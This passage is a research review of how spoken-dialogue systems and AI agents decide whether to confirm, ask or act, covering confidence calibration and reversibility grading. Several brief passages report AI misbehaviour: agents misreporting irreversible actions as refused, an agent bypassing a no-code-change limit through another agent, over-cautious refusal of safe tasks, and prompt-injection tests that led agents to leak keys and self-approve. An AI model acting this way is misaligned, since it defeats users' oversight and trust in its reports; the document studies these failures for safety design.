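| Ask | *p*·(*g* + 1.4 + 0.33*R*) + (1 − *p*)·(*g* + 2.1) |
| Reject | *p*·*R* |

The penalty is zero when the system accepts something it heard correctly or rejects something it misheard. The small numbers added to *g* are the average length of the user's reply and anything else the exchange required. The other two numbers are failure rates. When HIGGINS repeated back something wrong, users failed to correct it 82 percent of the time, which incurred the full penalty *M*. When it asked about something it had heard correctly, users failed to confirm it 33 percent of the time, and the system lost correct information.

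*M* and *R* depend on what the user said. When the user names a destination, *M* is 261.6, the average number of syllables before the user either reaches the wrong place or restates the goal. *R* is 15.0, the average number of syllables per useful piece of information.

For a landmark, both costs depend on *h*, the share of possible locations that the landmark rules out. A false landmark may force the system to start locating the user again, which takes 97 syllables on average, but only if it has ruled out the true location. Skantze takes the probability of that to be *h*, so *M* = 97*h*. The average piece of information ruled out 33.6 percent of locations, which gives

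*R* = 15 × log(1 − *h*) / log(1 − 0.336).

The ratio of logarithms is the number of average pieces of information that would narrow the search as much as the piece being measured. A mailbox, which rules out 78 percent of locations, counts as 3.7 average pieces, while a two-storey building, which rules out 12 percent, counts as 0.3.

Take "I want to go to an ATM", where *g* is 3. Asking costs 9.35*p* + 5.1(1 − *p*) and rejecting costs 15*p*. These are equal when *p* is 5.1 / 10.75, or 0.47. Accepting costs 261.6(1 − *p*), which equals the cost of asking when *p* is 256.5 / 265.85, or 0.96. Skantze's paper shows the thresholds only as crossing points on graphs. The figures here are calculated from its parameters:

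| The user mentions | *M* | *R* | Reject | Ask | Repeat back | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ATM as the destination | 261.6 | 15.0 | below 0.47 | 0.47 to 0.96 | never | above 0.96 |
| A mailbox | 75.9 | 55.8 | below 0.11 | 0.11 to 0.76 | 0.76 to 0.83 | above 0.83 |
| A two-storey building | 11.4 | 4.6 | below 0.71 | never | never | above 0.71 |

The confidence needed to accept rises with the cost of a misunderstanding, from 0.71 to 0.83 to 0.96. For the ATM and the mailbox, the rejection threshold is the same as Horvitz's asking threshold, so *M* does not affect it. HIGGINS should ask about a mailbox even at a confidence of 0.2, because a correct answer would be very useful. Knowing about a two-storey building helps so little that HIGGINS should never ask about one. For the building, at a confidence of 0.71, accepting and rejecting each cost about 3.3 syllables, and asking costs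 3.7.

Skantze presents the values as a first step. They came from conversations in which HIGGINS used hand-set thresholds. New thresholds would change how users behaved, so the values would have to be estimated again from new data. The paper does not test the method against the hand-set thresholds.

The model also handles one piece of information at a time. If the system's confidence is 80 percent for "red" and 20 percent for "left", the best response may be to ask only about "left". Allowing for this in an utterance with two uncertain parts raises the number of costs to estimate from 8 to 64.

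Counting syllables also leaves out harm outside the conversation. The figure of 261.6 syllables covers the talk that follows a wrong destination but not the walk there, and a syllable count would miss most of the harm done by a wrong purchase.

### When users do not correct the system

The 82 percent figure largely removes the case for implicit confirmation in HIGGINS. If the system has misheard the ATM request, accepting it silently adds 261.6 syllables, and repeating it back still adds 218.7 on average. By the same formulas, repeating back is the best choice at some confidence levels only if users miss fewer than about 66 percent of the errors. If they missed 10 percent, it would be the best choice at confidence levels from 0.80 to 0.99, which covers much of the range where the system should otherwise ask.

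Skantze suggests that the figure was so high because HIGGINS spoke short fragments without suitable intonation, and because users often did not realise what the fragments were for. Other systems did better. RoomLine's callers did not immediately correct 51.5 percent of wrong implicit confirmations, compared with 10 percent of wrong explicit ones.

Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues (2001), in *Error Detection in Spoken Human-Machine Interaction*, found that users of Dutch train timetable systems corrected 92 percent of wrong implicit confirmations. The analysis left out cases in which the user accepted an error, so this figure can't be compared with rates that include them. Making the corrections was awkward. The system asked one user who wanted to go from Eindhoven to Reuver on what day they wanted to travel from Eindhoven to Winsum. Answering such a question normally means accepting its premise.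 Users' replies to wrong implicit confirmations averaged seven words, compared with three when the system had understood, and only 15 percent of the replies to wrong confirmations contained a "no".

RoomLine callers did not immediately correct 118 wrong implicit confirmations. They corrected 49 of these later, nearly always because the error interfered with their booking. Of the 69 they never corrected, only 14 mattered to the task. Callers seem to have focused on correcting the errors that would affect the result, provided they noticed them.

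A system still should not treat silence as strong evidence. After an implicit confirmation, RoomLine raised its confidence in a value to 0.95 unless it recognized a "no" or a new value. Bohus's counts show that 0.95 was too high. Overall, 71 percent of the values that RoomLine repeated back were right, compared with 82 percent of those that callers did not try to correct. For explicit confirmations, the share of correct values rose from 81 to 98 percent.

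Bohus replaced such rules with a statistical model that learned from past conversations how much each kind of reply should change the system's confidence. In a trial with 40 non-native speakers, the success rate was 81 percent with the model and 74 percent with the old rules. The difference was statistically significant once the analysis accounted for how badly the recogniser had misheard each caller. The evidence for the optimised thresholds is weaker, because none of these studies tested them on users.

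### What voice assistants kept

Design guides for commercial voice assistants also distinguish implicit from explicit confirmation, and base the choice on the stakes. Amazon tells developers of Alexa apps to confirm explicitly when an error would cost money or lose the customer's progress, as when Alexa reads out a total of $36.47 and asks whether to place the order. It recommends implicit confirmation when a mistake is unlikely. Google advises developers to use explicit confirmation rarely, for actions that are hard to undo and for details such as names and addresses where a misunderstanding would cause serious problems. It suggests no confirmation for simple inputs that the recogniser usually gets right, such as yes or no. Nuance's *Requesting confirmation* cautions that needless confirmation can double the length of a conversation.

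Google also tells developers to expect corrections after both explicit and implicit confirmations. The findings from HIGGINS and RoomLine suggest that developers should not rely on users to correct errors after an implicit confirmation, especially when the action is final. Google gives the example of sending a message to someone called Lola. The assistant should read out the exact text and get approval before sending it, because otherwise the user might learn of an error only from Lola.

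Researchers have also pursued Skantze's idea of asking only about the doubtful part of an utterance. *Proactive for Uncertainty* (2026) describes a system that finds the low-confidence parts of a transcript and asks the speaker about them. In one example, from a discussion of bank loans, the system had transcribed "gradation" as "radiation", and a few questions reduced the share of wrong words from 41 to 2.4 percent. In another, the system still wrote "Zoe" after the user spelled out the name "Dunzo".

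## Measuring how sure the system is of what the user meant

Confidence scores in spoken dialogue systems estimated whether the system had heard the caller correctly. An agent that receives typed instructions gets the user's exact words, but it can still misunderstand what the user wants. To apply a threshold, it needs an estimate of the probability that it is right, and "right" can mean several things.

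### Three doubts in one score

When a user tells an assistant to book the Friday flight to Lisbon, the assistant can fail in three ways. The request doesn't specify which Friday, so the assistant may pick the wrong one. It may choose a flight that doesn't fit the request, such as one from the wrong airport. The booking may also go wrong, for instance if the airline's site switches to a higher fare at checkout.

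An assistant can't decide whether to ask the user a question from its overall chance of success alone. Suppose it has a 90 percent chance of reading the date correctly, a 99 percent chance of then choosing a suitable flight, and a 99 percent chance of then booking it properly. Its overall chance of success is 88 percent. If the figures for the date and the booking are swapped, the overall chance is still 88 percent. Asking about the date would remove most of the risk in the first case but almost none in the second.

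*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) sorts 120 papers partly by the source of uncertainty. It pairs ambiguity in a request with a clarifying question, a gap in the model's knowledge with a search, and an unreliable tool with a second check. The sources also include errors carried forward from earlier steps or passed on by other agents.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) tested whether a model can report doubt about the request separately from confidence in its action. At each step, the agent rated how much the request left open, from 0 (only one correct reading) to 1 (critical details missing). It then chose an action and stated how confident it was in that choice. If the first rating reached 0.5, the agent had to ask for clarification. Matsnev made half the tasks ambiguous by deleting details such as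 colour from shopping requests and by replacing household instructions with vague ones like "put a mug somewhere".

Matsnev tested five models, including GPT-5.1, and scored them on F1, which combines the share of ambiguous requests that an agent asked about with the share of its questions that were warranted. Using the separate rating instead of a single confidence score raised average F1 from 0.39 to 0.68 on the household tasks and from 0.18 to 0.46 on the shopping tasks.

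These gains are large, but the starting scores were low. Because half the requests were ambiguous, an agent that asked every time would score an F1 of 0.67. The separate rating barely beat that score in the household and did much worse in the shop, although F1 doesn't measure how much needless questions annoy people. In the household, GPT-5.1 asked for clarification on 48 percent of the ambiguous requests, and 94 percent of its questions were warranted. In the shop, it asked for clarification on only 11 percent of the ambiguous requests, and most of its questions concerned requests that were already complete.

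The ratings also meant different things on different kinds of task. Raising DeepSeek-v3.2's threshold for asking from 0.5 to 0.75 improved its F1 from 0.72 to 0.88 on household tasks but cut it from 0.61 to 0.19 on shopping tasks. A designer would have to tune the threshold separately for each kind of task, and Horvitz's method was meant to avoid this weakness of hand-set thresholds.

### What calibration means

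A calibrated system is right in 80 percent of the cases in which it states 80 percent confidence, and likewise at every other level. Suppose four assistants each handle 100 requests, and each understands 80 of them correctly:

| Assistant | Stated confidence | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% on all 100 (80 right) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| B | 90% on 50 (45 right), 70% on 50 (35 right) | 0 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
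| C | 99% on 50 (45 right), 95% on 50 (35 right) | 0.17 | 0.66 | 0.19 |
| D | 60% on all 100 (80 right) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of cases the system gets right. AUROC measures ranking, as the chance that a randomly chosen correct case has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties count as half, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). It reflects both calibration and ranking, and lower is better.

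Assistant A is perfectly calibrated, but it gives every request the same score, so the score can't help it decide which ones to ask about. Assistant C separates easy requests from hard ones as well as B does, but its scores are too high to compare with a threshold calculated from how bad each kind of mistake would be.

Overconfidence matters more when a mistake would cost more. With a question priced at €0.50, the threshold for acting without asking was 0.999 for a €500 mistake and 0.5 for a €1 mistake. An assistant that states a confidence slightly above 0.999 but is right only 95 percent of the time will skip the question when a mistake costs €500 and lose €25 on average, fifty times the cost of asking. When a mistake costs €1, its true accuracy is still well above the threshold, so it would skip the question even if its stated confidence were accurate.

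Overconfidence is also hardest to detect where it does the most damage. To be 95 percent sure that an assistant errs less than once in a thousand cases, a developer needs about 3,000 test cases without a single error, but most experiments on agents use a few hundred tasks.

### Four ways to get a number

Language models produce text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Developers can ask the model for its confidence, or infer it from how the model behaves:

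| Method | How it works | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The model writes a number beside its action | Only the model's text | The number is usually too high |
| Agreement between samples | The developer runs the same request several times and compares the results | Several times the computing, and actions that are safe to repeat | Every run may share the same misreading |
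| Token probabilities | A program reads how likely the model considered each token it wrote | Access that many commercial services don't give | Several wordings of one idea look like doubt |
| Trained estimator | A separate program learns from past cases to predict success | Past cases with known outcomes, and sometimes the model's internal activity | New cases may differ from the past ones |

Stated confidence takes little compute to obtain and works with any model, but GPT-5.1's was too high on all five of Matsnev's benchmarks, with calibration errors between 0.24 and 0.66.

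Agreement between runs is easiest to measure when the output is a short answer, because software can group "Paris" and "It's Paris" as the same answer. Actions are harder to compare. As Lin and colleagues point out, two different database queries can return the same result, and whether two clicks in a browser are equivalent depends on the goal. A developer also can't rerun an action that sends a message without sending the message again. And if a model habitually interprets "Friday" as this Friday, all ten runs will agree on a date the user may not have meant.

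In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared these signals on long web research tasks. They used five models with downloadable weights because the companies behind closed models don't release all the token probabilities. The confidence a model stated at the end of a task separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.85. It beat the token measures in nearly every setting and usually beat agreement across eight runs, which took eight times the computing.

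Token probabilities sometimes predict success better than a model's stated confidence. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) found this in Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, before any special training. The model's stated confidence predicted success only about as well as guessing. Hathidara then rewarded the model for stating a confidence that matched the outcome of the whole task. In a simulated household, this cut its calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without reducing its success rate.

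Nearly all these experiments measure whether the agent completed a task or answered correctly. The Lisbon assistant needs a slightly different probability, that it understood what the user meant, because it could be rightly confident of completing a booking and still book the wrong Friday.

### Correcting the number, then deciding

A simple kind of trained estimator replaces the model's stated confidence with the success rate of past cases that had similar scores. If the model was right in 30 percent of the cases where it stated 95 percent, the estimator replaces 95 percent with 30 percent.

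In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) applied this correction to Qwen3-8B, a small model that can reason step by step before answering. On questions about obscure facts, the correction cut the calibration error from 0.618 to 0.029. They then put the corrected probability into the model's instructions and let the model decide whether to answer at once or take a penalty to look something up first.

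The first experiment tested whether the model could make such a decision at all, using a game with three boxes and one prize. The model could pick a box or check one first, but checking multiplied its eventual reward by a number γ between 0 and 1. The best policy is to pick a box once its probability of holding the prize exceeds γ. This threshold is higher when checking reduces the reward less. When the instructions listed the probabilities for each box, the model followed the best policy in 94 percent of games. Without them, it did so in 23 percent.

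That comparison is less striking than it looks, because nobody could play optimally without knowing the probabilities. The model managed only 20 percent when Ding and colleagues gave it the probabilities but turned off its step-by-step reasoning, which is more informative because it shows that the model needed both.

The gains in more realistic tasks were small. On the factual questions, the average reward rose from 0.283 to 0.293, compared with 0.213 for always looking things up and 0.226 for never doing so. In another task, the model had to write code to read a file whose format it could only guess from the file's name. A separate small program estimated the probability of each format. A model trained without these estimates always ran a test before its main code, however large the penalty for testing. A model trained with them varied its behaviour with the penalty, but its reward rose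 only from 0.259 to 0.268.

In the experiments on penalties, models made better choices when estimating confidence was a separate step, and this method supports that separation. The estimate is still not good enough for every action. If an assistant stated a confidence of 0.999 with a remaining error of 0.029, its true accuracy would be 0.97, and it would still lose an average of €15 per €500 action.

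Correction also can't help a model whose scores put cases in the wrong order. In one of Lin and colleagues' experiments, the small model Llama-3.1-8B tended to give failed runs higher chances of success than successful ones (AUROC 0.29). Correction reduced its calibration error to below 0.001 by giving nearly every case the same number, as assistant A does. In another experiment, 25 runs with known outcomes were often enough to improve calibration, but even 200 did not improve the ranking.

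### How doubt builds up over several steps

A long task usually has a lower chance of success than any one of its steps. If each of 20 steps has a 95 percent chance of success and the steps are independent, the whole task has a 36 percent chance. But an agent's errors are rarely independent. For two steps with success probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, the chance that both succeed is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))√(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

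where ρ is the correlation between them. Lin and colleagues illustrate the extremes with a coin toss. If both steps succeed on heads, each has a probability of 0.5 and so does the pair, although multiplying gives 0.25. If one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, the pair never succeeds. An agent can therefore be perfectly calibrated at every step and still be wrong about the task.

Suppose the woman also wants a hotel and a car from Friday, and the assistant is 95 percent sure which Friday she means. If that is the only doubt, there is a 95 percent chance that all three bookings are right and a 5 percent chance that all three are wrong, because they depend on the same date. Multiplying the three probabilities would give an 86 percent chance that all are right, but that calculation wrongly treats the bookings as independent. One question about the date would settle the doubt for all three.

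Lin and colleagues measured this effect in ALFWorld, a simulated household, where a planning program could determine whether each step took the agent further from its goal. For the model Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gave a 0.49 chance of completing them without such a setback, while the actual chance was 0.62.

Multiplying an agent's stated confidences tends to overestimate its chance of overall success, because overconfidence compounds across steps. An agent that states 95 percent confidence at each of four independent steps, but is right 80 percent of the time at each, would calculate an 81 percent chance of overall success when the true chance is 41 percent.

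A combined score can also look more useful than it is. On Matsnev's household tasks, an average based on multiplying GPT-5.1's step confidences predicted failure very well, with AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.96. Replacing the confidences with random numbers worked about as well. Failed runs had more steps, and multiplying more numbers below 1 gives a smaller result, so the score mostly measured the number of steps.

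The alternative is to ask the agent at each step how likely the whole task is to succeed. Lin and colleagues tried this with four models and compared the answers with a baseline based only on the number of steps taken. On household tasks, the step count predicted success much better than Qwen3.5-9B did, with an AUROC of 0.76 against 0.53. On short question-answering tasks, neither the step count nor another Qwen model was clearly better. Gemini 3.1 Pro was better than the step count at ranking successes above failures on these tasks, but its estimates were far worse calibrated.

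All four models' estimates were too optimistic late in their runs. Qwen3.5-9B's estimates were 12 points too low over the first ten steps and 42 points too high over the last ten of its 50 allowed steps. Averaging over the whole run hides much of the error because the early and late errors partly cancel. The model's confidence in individual steps was too low throughout.

The two household models often made mistakes early and with high confidence. In runs with an error, the first one came about a third of the way through for Qwen and a fifth of the way through for Llama. Their average confidence in the wrong action was about 85 percent, and they still completed the task in at most a tenth of these runs.

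Li and colleagues found a similar problem in web research. Halfway through a task, none of their signals had an average AUROC above 0.60. One reason is that agents kept changing direction, at least eight times per run on average on BrowseComp, a test with hard-to-find answers. Their early confidence therefore often concerned a line of search they later dropped. This matters less when the agent can finish and then start again, as Li and colleagues recommend for research. But if an agent buys a ticket on step five, the better estimate it has by step thirty comes too late to inform the purchase.

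Training helped Hathidara's agent recognise from the first step which tasks it was likely to fail. It was much less able to tell successful and failing attempts at the same task apart. Such a score could help an agent decline a task that is too hard for it, but is less useful for catching a mistake partway through.

### Whether newer models are better calibrated

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, a quarter of which nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Someone who guessed at random among the four options and always stated 25 percent would expect 0.1875, and five of the models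 did worse than that.

Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation, and more reasoning generally helped. Newer models were not reliably better, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the most recent, had by far the worst score, at 0.367. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that commercial models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. Applying the same correction for overconfidence to every task would therefore make calibration worse on the easiest ones.

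Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for first place in *ConfidenceBench*, but its good calibration on that quiz did not carry over to working as an agent. When Lin and colleagues had it search for answers over several steps, its confidence estimates were 25 points too high even early in the task. It answered more questions correctly than Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024, but its calibration error was about twice as large (0.248 against 0.125).

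### Pausing without a probability

If no estimate can reliably distinguish 0.999 from 0.95, a designer can base the decision to pause on something else. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, argue that an agent should pause when the operation it is about to perform lacks something it requires, however confident the model is. They call this *informed abstention* and describe three gaps that should trigger it:

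- **Specification:** a required detail is missing. "Give Sarah a bonus" doesn't state the amount, the reason or which Sarah. The agent should ask for those details.
- **Verification:** the agent can't confirm something it depends on, such as whether its last action worked. It should make one limited check, then hand over to a person if that fails.
- **Authority:** the action makes a binding commitment or a major change that the user has not specifically approved. The agent should describe the action and ask for approval.

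They tested this with seven models in 144 simulated scenarios about staff records and computer systems. In 120 hazardous scenarios, something was missing and the agent should have stopped, while in the 24 safe ones, the user had supplied everything and the agent should have gone ahead. With no special instructions, the models stopped in 51 to 80 percent of the hazardous scenarios. Software that checked for the three gaps before each action raised this to between 88 and 91 percent, and the agents still completed 75 to 92 percent of the safe tasks.

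Written instructions to be careful had much less predictable effects. They made GPT-4o stop more often in hazardous scenarios, but it completed only one of the 24 safe tasks, down from 19. Each safe task counts for about four percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

The assistant still has to estimate what the user meant when these checks are in place. The check for missing details would stop a flight booking that had no date, but not one where the assistant had guessed this Friday and filled it in, because the date field would no longer be empty. The woman could still catch a wrong date when the authority check showed it to her before the purchase, but only if she read it.

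## Grading actions by the damage a mistake would do

The threshold for acting without asking depends on both the agent's confidence and the harm a mistake could do, but the agent seldom has a monetary estimate of that harm. Designers usually grade actions by how harmful a mistake could be instead, and decide for each grade whether the agent may act without asking.

### What makes a mistake expensive

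Most grading schemes start with whether the user can undo the action, which often has no simple yes-or-no answer. *From Interaction to Impact* (Zhang, Schoop and colleagues, 2024) began with three levels for actions in phone apps: the user can undo them at once, in several steps, or only with outside help. Workshops with 12 specialists added time limits and stages. Some messaging apps let a user retract a message for only about two minutes. An order is easy to cancel before it ships, but afterwards the customer has to send the goods back. Undoing an action can also leave traces, such as an editing history or a confirmation email.

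The cost also depends on what the action affects:

| What raises the cost | Cheaper mistake | More expensive mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people or records | Changing one customer's address | Changing 40,000 addresses |
| Money | Reserving a table | Buying a nonrefundable ticket |
| Privacy | Saving medical notes in the wrong private folder | Sending them to the wrong person |
| Legal effect | Saving a draft contract | Signing it |
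| Later steps | A wrong date the user corrects at once | A wrong date after the agent has booked a hotel and a car |

*Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026), a guide by Anthropic's deputy security chief, gives a quick estimate of the damage a mistake would do by multiplying its scope by its severity. If correcting one customer's address by hand takes ten seconds, correcting 40,000 takes 111 hours.

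Mistakes that nobody notices keep doing damage. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a phone command to turn off a garden watering system. If the command fails, the owner may not find out until the water bill arrives.

Whether an action can be undone doesn't determine how much damage a mistake would do. Anthropic had Claude rate the risk of groups of agent actions from 1 (no consequences if something goes wrong) to 10 (possibly substantial harm). Sending meeting reminders averaged 1.7, although a reminder can't be taken back once people have read it. Installing fixes on live web applications averaged 3.6, although engineers can often restore the previous version. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4, although this doesn't change the records. These are a model's estimates, and some of the actions may have been simulations, but the order is plausible. An assistant that asked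 only before irreversible changes would ask about the reminder and might not ask about the other two.

### Magentic-UI's action guard

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe a Microsoft research prototype whose agents browse the web, run code and handle files. Every action they propose first passes through an "action guard", which works in three steps:

1. The developer labels each type of action in advance as always irreversible (uploading a file), maybe irreversible (clicking a button) or never irreversible (scrolling).
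2. The system carries out "never" actions immediately and shows the user an approval prompt for "always" actions.
3. For "maybe" actions, a language model with special instructions judges whether this particular action needs the user's approval.

The middle label is needed because a click can open a menu or submit a payment. With the fixed labels, the model doesn't have to judge every scroll and can't let an upload through unseen.

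Mozannar and colleagues watched 12 people use the system for an hour each, on tasks that included ordering a pizza. Half of them thought the agent did not need approval to add an item to the shopping cart, which suggests that the guard was too cautious about some clicks. Participants did want prompts before payments, emails and subscriptions, and two preferred more prompts than strictly necessary.

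They also ran 24 scenarios designed to trick the agent, for example with instructions hidden in a web page. None succeeded under the default settings. When the researchers turned the protections off and used GPT-4o, hidden instructions got the agent to send out private keys and to log in to its own interface to approve its own actions. But the protections also included isolated software containers and a browser without the user's passwords, so the comparison doesn't show how much the guard contributed.

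The larger tests of task performance approved every action automatically, so they provide no evidence about the guard either. Mozannar and colleagues do not report how often the model lets a harmful click through, which is what a designer would most want to know.

### Grades for tools and cloud operations

Many agents connect to outside software through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to tools. The Model Context Protocol (2026) lets developers attach four labels to a tool, indicating whether it only reads data, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call has any further effect, and whether it interacts with outside systems. An agent should assume that an unlabeled tool can make destructive changes and reach outside systems.

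These labels have no way to express that a mistake can be put right for a fee. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, add this in a scheme with five classes:

| Class | What recovery takes | Default rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing outside the agent | Act |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded earlier state, before any outsider has seen the change | Act, then tell the user |
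| R2, compensable | A further action that reaches an acceptable result at a known, limited cost | Ask, or spend from an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Help from a person or outside process, or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery is possible, as when the agent discloses a secret | Never act alone |

An action with several effects gets the class of its worst effect, and unknown actions get R4. The classes do not measure the size of the loss. A nonrefundable €2 bus ticket and a nonrefundable €2,000 flight are equally irreversible, so Waghmare and Sufi say reversibility cannot replace a separate judgement of severity.

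*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) scores how reversible a proposed action is, from 0 to 1. The program looks for a sequence of steps that would undo the action and gives the sequence the score of its lowest-scoring step. An exact reversal scores *w*, the confidence a human expert has assigned to that reversal. A reversal with a loss, such as a cancellation fee, scores *w*(1 − *loss*), so a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.1 give 0.855. An irreversible step scores 0. The program refuses any action that scores below 0.80.

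Kang and colleagues tested this on simulated customer service with six models. In airline tasks, it raised the average score of four of them by 0.11 to 0.18. In retail tasks, it lowered scores by treating irreversible actions as unwanted. It blocked returns and exchanges because they had effects outside the system, although customers can have good reasons to request them, and one model's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The airline gains may have come from making fewer changes, because a version that recognised almost no way to undo anything, and so refused nearly every change, did about as well in one airline test as the full version.

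Schemes for cloud computing grade actions by the kind of operation. In AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, agents may read without approval, but a low-risk change needs one reviewer. Payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval, which can mean several reviewers. The grade can also depend on circumstances, such as an unusual time of day. *User authorized actions* (2025), part of AWS's Cloudscape Design System, recommends simple approval for adding a tag to a server and an additional confirmation for deleting resources. Waghmare and Sufi would let the agent add the tag and report it afterwards, if the agent could undo the change itself.

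*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) classifies actions by both reversibility and impact, which would separate a bus ticket from a flight. According to the paper, having too few grades makes the system block safe actions, while having too many makes the classification a burden to maintain.

Finer grades do not necessarily mean fewer prompts. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to records of 1,209 ordinary agent runs. The rules would have produced 1,904 prompts, compared with 1,895 under a simple rule based on whether an action reads or writes. One likely reason is that few actions qualify as restorable. They classed only 31 of the 203 tools in their registry that change anything as R1.

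### Where grades go wrong

The same action can be harmless or seriously damaging depending on context. Adding a tag is usually safe, but if a company's software shuts down every server tagged "temporary" each night, the wrong tag can take a service offline. Opening a web page looks like reading, but the address the agent requests can carry private data to whoever runs the site. Waghmare and Sufi's rules therefore raise such an action to R4 once the agent has read data, unless the user has approved the destination. In 29 recorded runs where an attack had succeeded, this would have stopped the harmful action every time, compared with 18 times for the simple read/write rule.

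Labels also help only when someone supplies them. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) examined 2,766 tools and found that 58.8 percent had no safety labels. An agent that followed the cautious defaults for unlabeled tools would treat many harmless lookups as destructive. Automated searches for destructive tools can miss most of them. In *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026), human coders identified 319 destructive tools in a sample of 40 code collections, and an automated search flagged only 54. The same study estimates that about nine in ten destructive tools have no confirmation step on the server, so the agent's own check may be the only one.

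A developer can also mislabel a tool, by accident or on purpose, and under the Model Context Protocol, agents should not trust labels from untrusted servers. Even an honest developer may not consider everyone a mistake could hurt. Zhang and colleagues include harm to other people, such as when an app user shares a contact's details without consent. The developer may see this as a harmless way to add information, and the contact has no say in the label.

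People disagree about grades even when they apply the same definitions. Zhang and colleagues' annotators chose the same reversibility category only 55.5 percent of the time. Sufi, using suggestions from an AI system, rated 148 tools that already had a draft class in the registry. His ratings matched the draft class for 75 tools and were higher for 67 of the other 73. Some differences came from questions the definitions left open, such as whether to count a notification that an outsider might see.

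Using a model's judgement instead of the labels introduces other errors. Zhang and colleagues tested five models from 2023 and 2024 on whether an agent should carry out an action alone, confirm it first or leave it to the user. The best model matched the human rating 58 percent of the time, while always answering "confirm" would have matched 49 percent. One model rated clearing an already empty calculator history as a significant action. Newer models may well do better, but people disagree about the ratings, which limits how much any accuracy figure can mean.

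An attacker can deceive even a capable model. AWS warns that if a model judging risk reads the same untrusted text as the agent, an attacker can write that text to make a request look safe. AWS recommends that fixed rules make the decision, with a model's risk assessment used only as an extra input that the rules check. Magentic-UI's guard lets the model make the final decision on clicks, which is risky if an attacker can influence what the model reads.

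### Making mistakes cheaper

A designer can often reduce the damage itself, so that the agent no longer needs to ask. Undo does this only if the user notices the mistake in time. Suppose a wrong action costs €500 if nobody notices and €1 to reverse if the user does. With *d* as the chance of noticing in time, the average cost of a mistake is

*d* × €1 + (1 − *d*) × €500.

If a question costs €0.50, the confidence needed to act without asking changes as follows:

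| Chance of noticing in time | Average cost of a mistake | Confidence needed to act |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | €500.00 | 0.999 |
| 90% | €50.90 | 0.990 |
| 99% | €5.99 | 0.917 |
| 100% | €1.00 | 0.500 |

Even if users find the undo button in time nine times out of ten, the threshold for acting without asking is still demanding. Cloudscape Design System recommends that the agent list what it has changed and put a "Revert changes" option beside the completed action, which should help users notice mistakes. But the agent's report has to be accurate. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes agents that carried out an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused. A user who believed such a report would have no reason to look for damage.

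Clinton recommends that an agent that handles email and reads the open web should write drafts but never send them to outsiders without human review. The agent can then finish its work without interrupting anyone, and the user reads the message when ready to send it.

A short delay lets the user stop an action without having to approve it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) describes a middle tier in which the agent announces what it will do and gives the user about 30 seconds to cancel. This treats silence as consent, as implicit confirmation did in spoken dialogue systems, where users often let errors stand. It also doesn't help a user who is away from the screen. Holding a non-urgent email for an hour does little harm and gives the user a much better chance of catching a mistake.

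A spending cap limits how much money a mistake can lose. If asking the user costs €0.50 and a cap lowers the worst loss from €500 to €10, the confidence an agent needs to act without asking falls from 0.999 to 0.95. The cap has to apply to total spending, because an agent with a €10 limit per purchase can still lose €500 in fifty purchases. A spending cap also doesn't limit the harm from a leak of private data.

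Designers can also remove an action altogether. Clinton suggests taking "delete" out of the agent's list of tools if the main fear is losing a database. This works only if the agent can't delete the database another way, such as through a browser or a command line. During an outage at Anthropic, an agent that could not change code itself got around that limit by asking another agent to write a fix. A person still had to review the fix before it went live.

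### When undo is an illusion

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full, the agent must be able to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. A system can have an undo command even when none of these conditions holds.

They tested several such commands on small examples. In one, an agent edited a file and a colleague then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's mistake but also erased the colleague's work. A program that merged the two versions kept the colleague's work, but it stopped and left the file unchanged when both edits were on the same line. In another example, an agent created a database table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its earlier state but destroyed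 the new row. A check that only compared the database before the table was created and after it was deleted would have counted this as a perfect recovery.

Recovery also depended on details missing from the tool's name. Reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. All three lost text in a richer editor, so "close tab" has no single correct grade. These cases show how undo can fail, but Waghmare and Sufi chose them to probe particular claims about recovery, so they can't be used to estimate how often it fails.

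A backup doesn't help once an outsider has read a private message, because the reader will still know what it said even if the sender deletes every copy. Safeguards such as a draft or a delay therefore have to come before the message is sent.

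## Choosing between a question and an action

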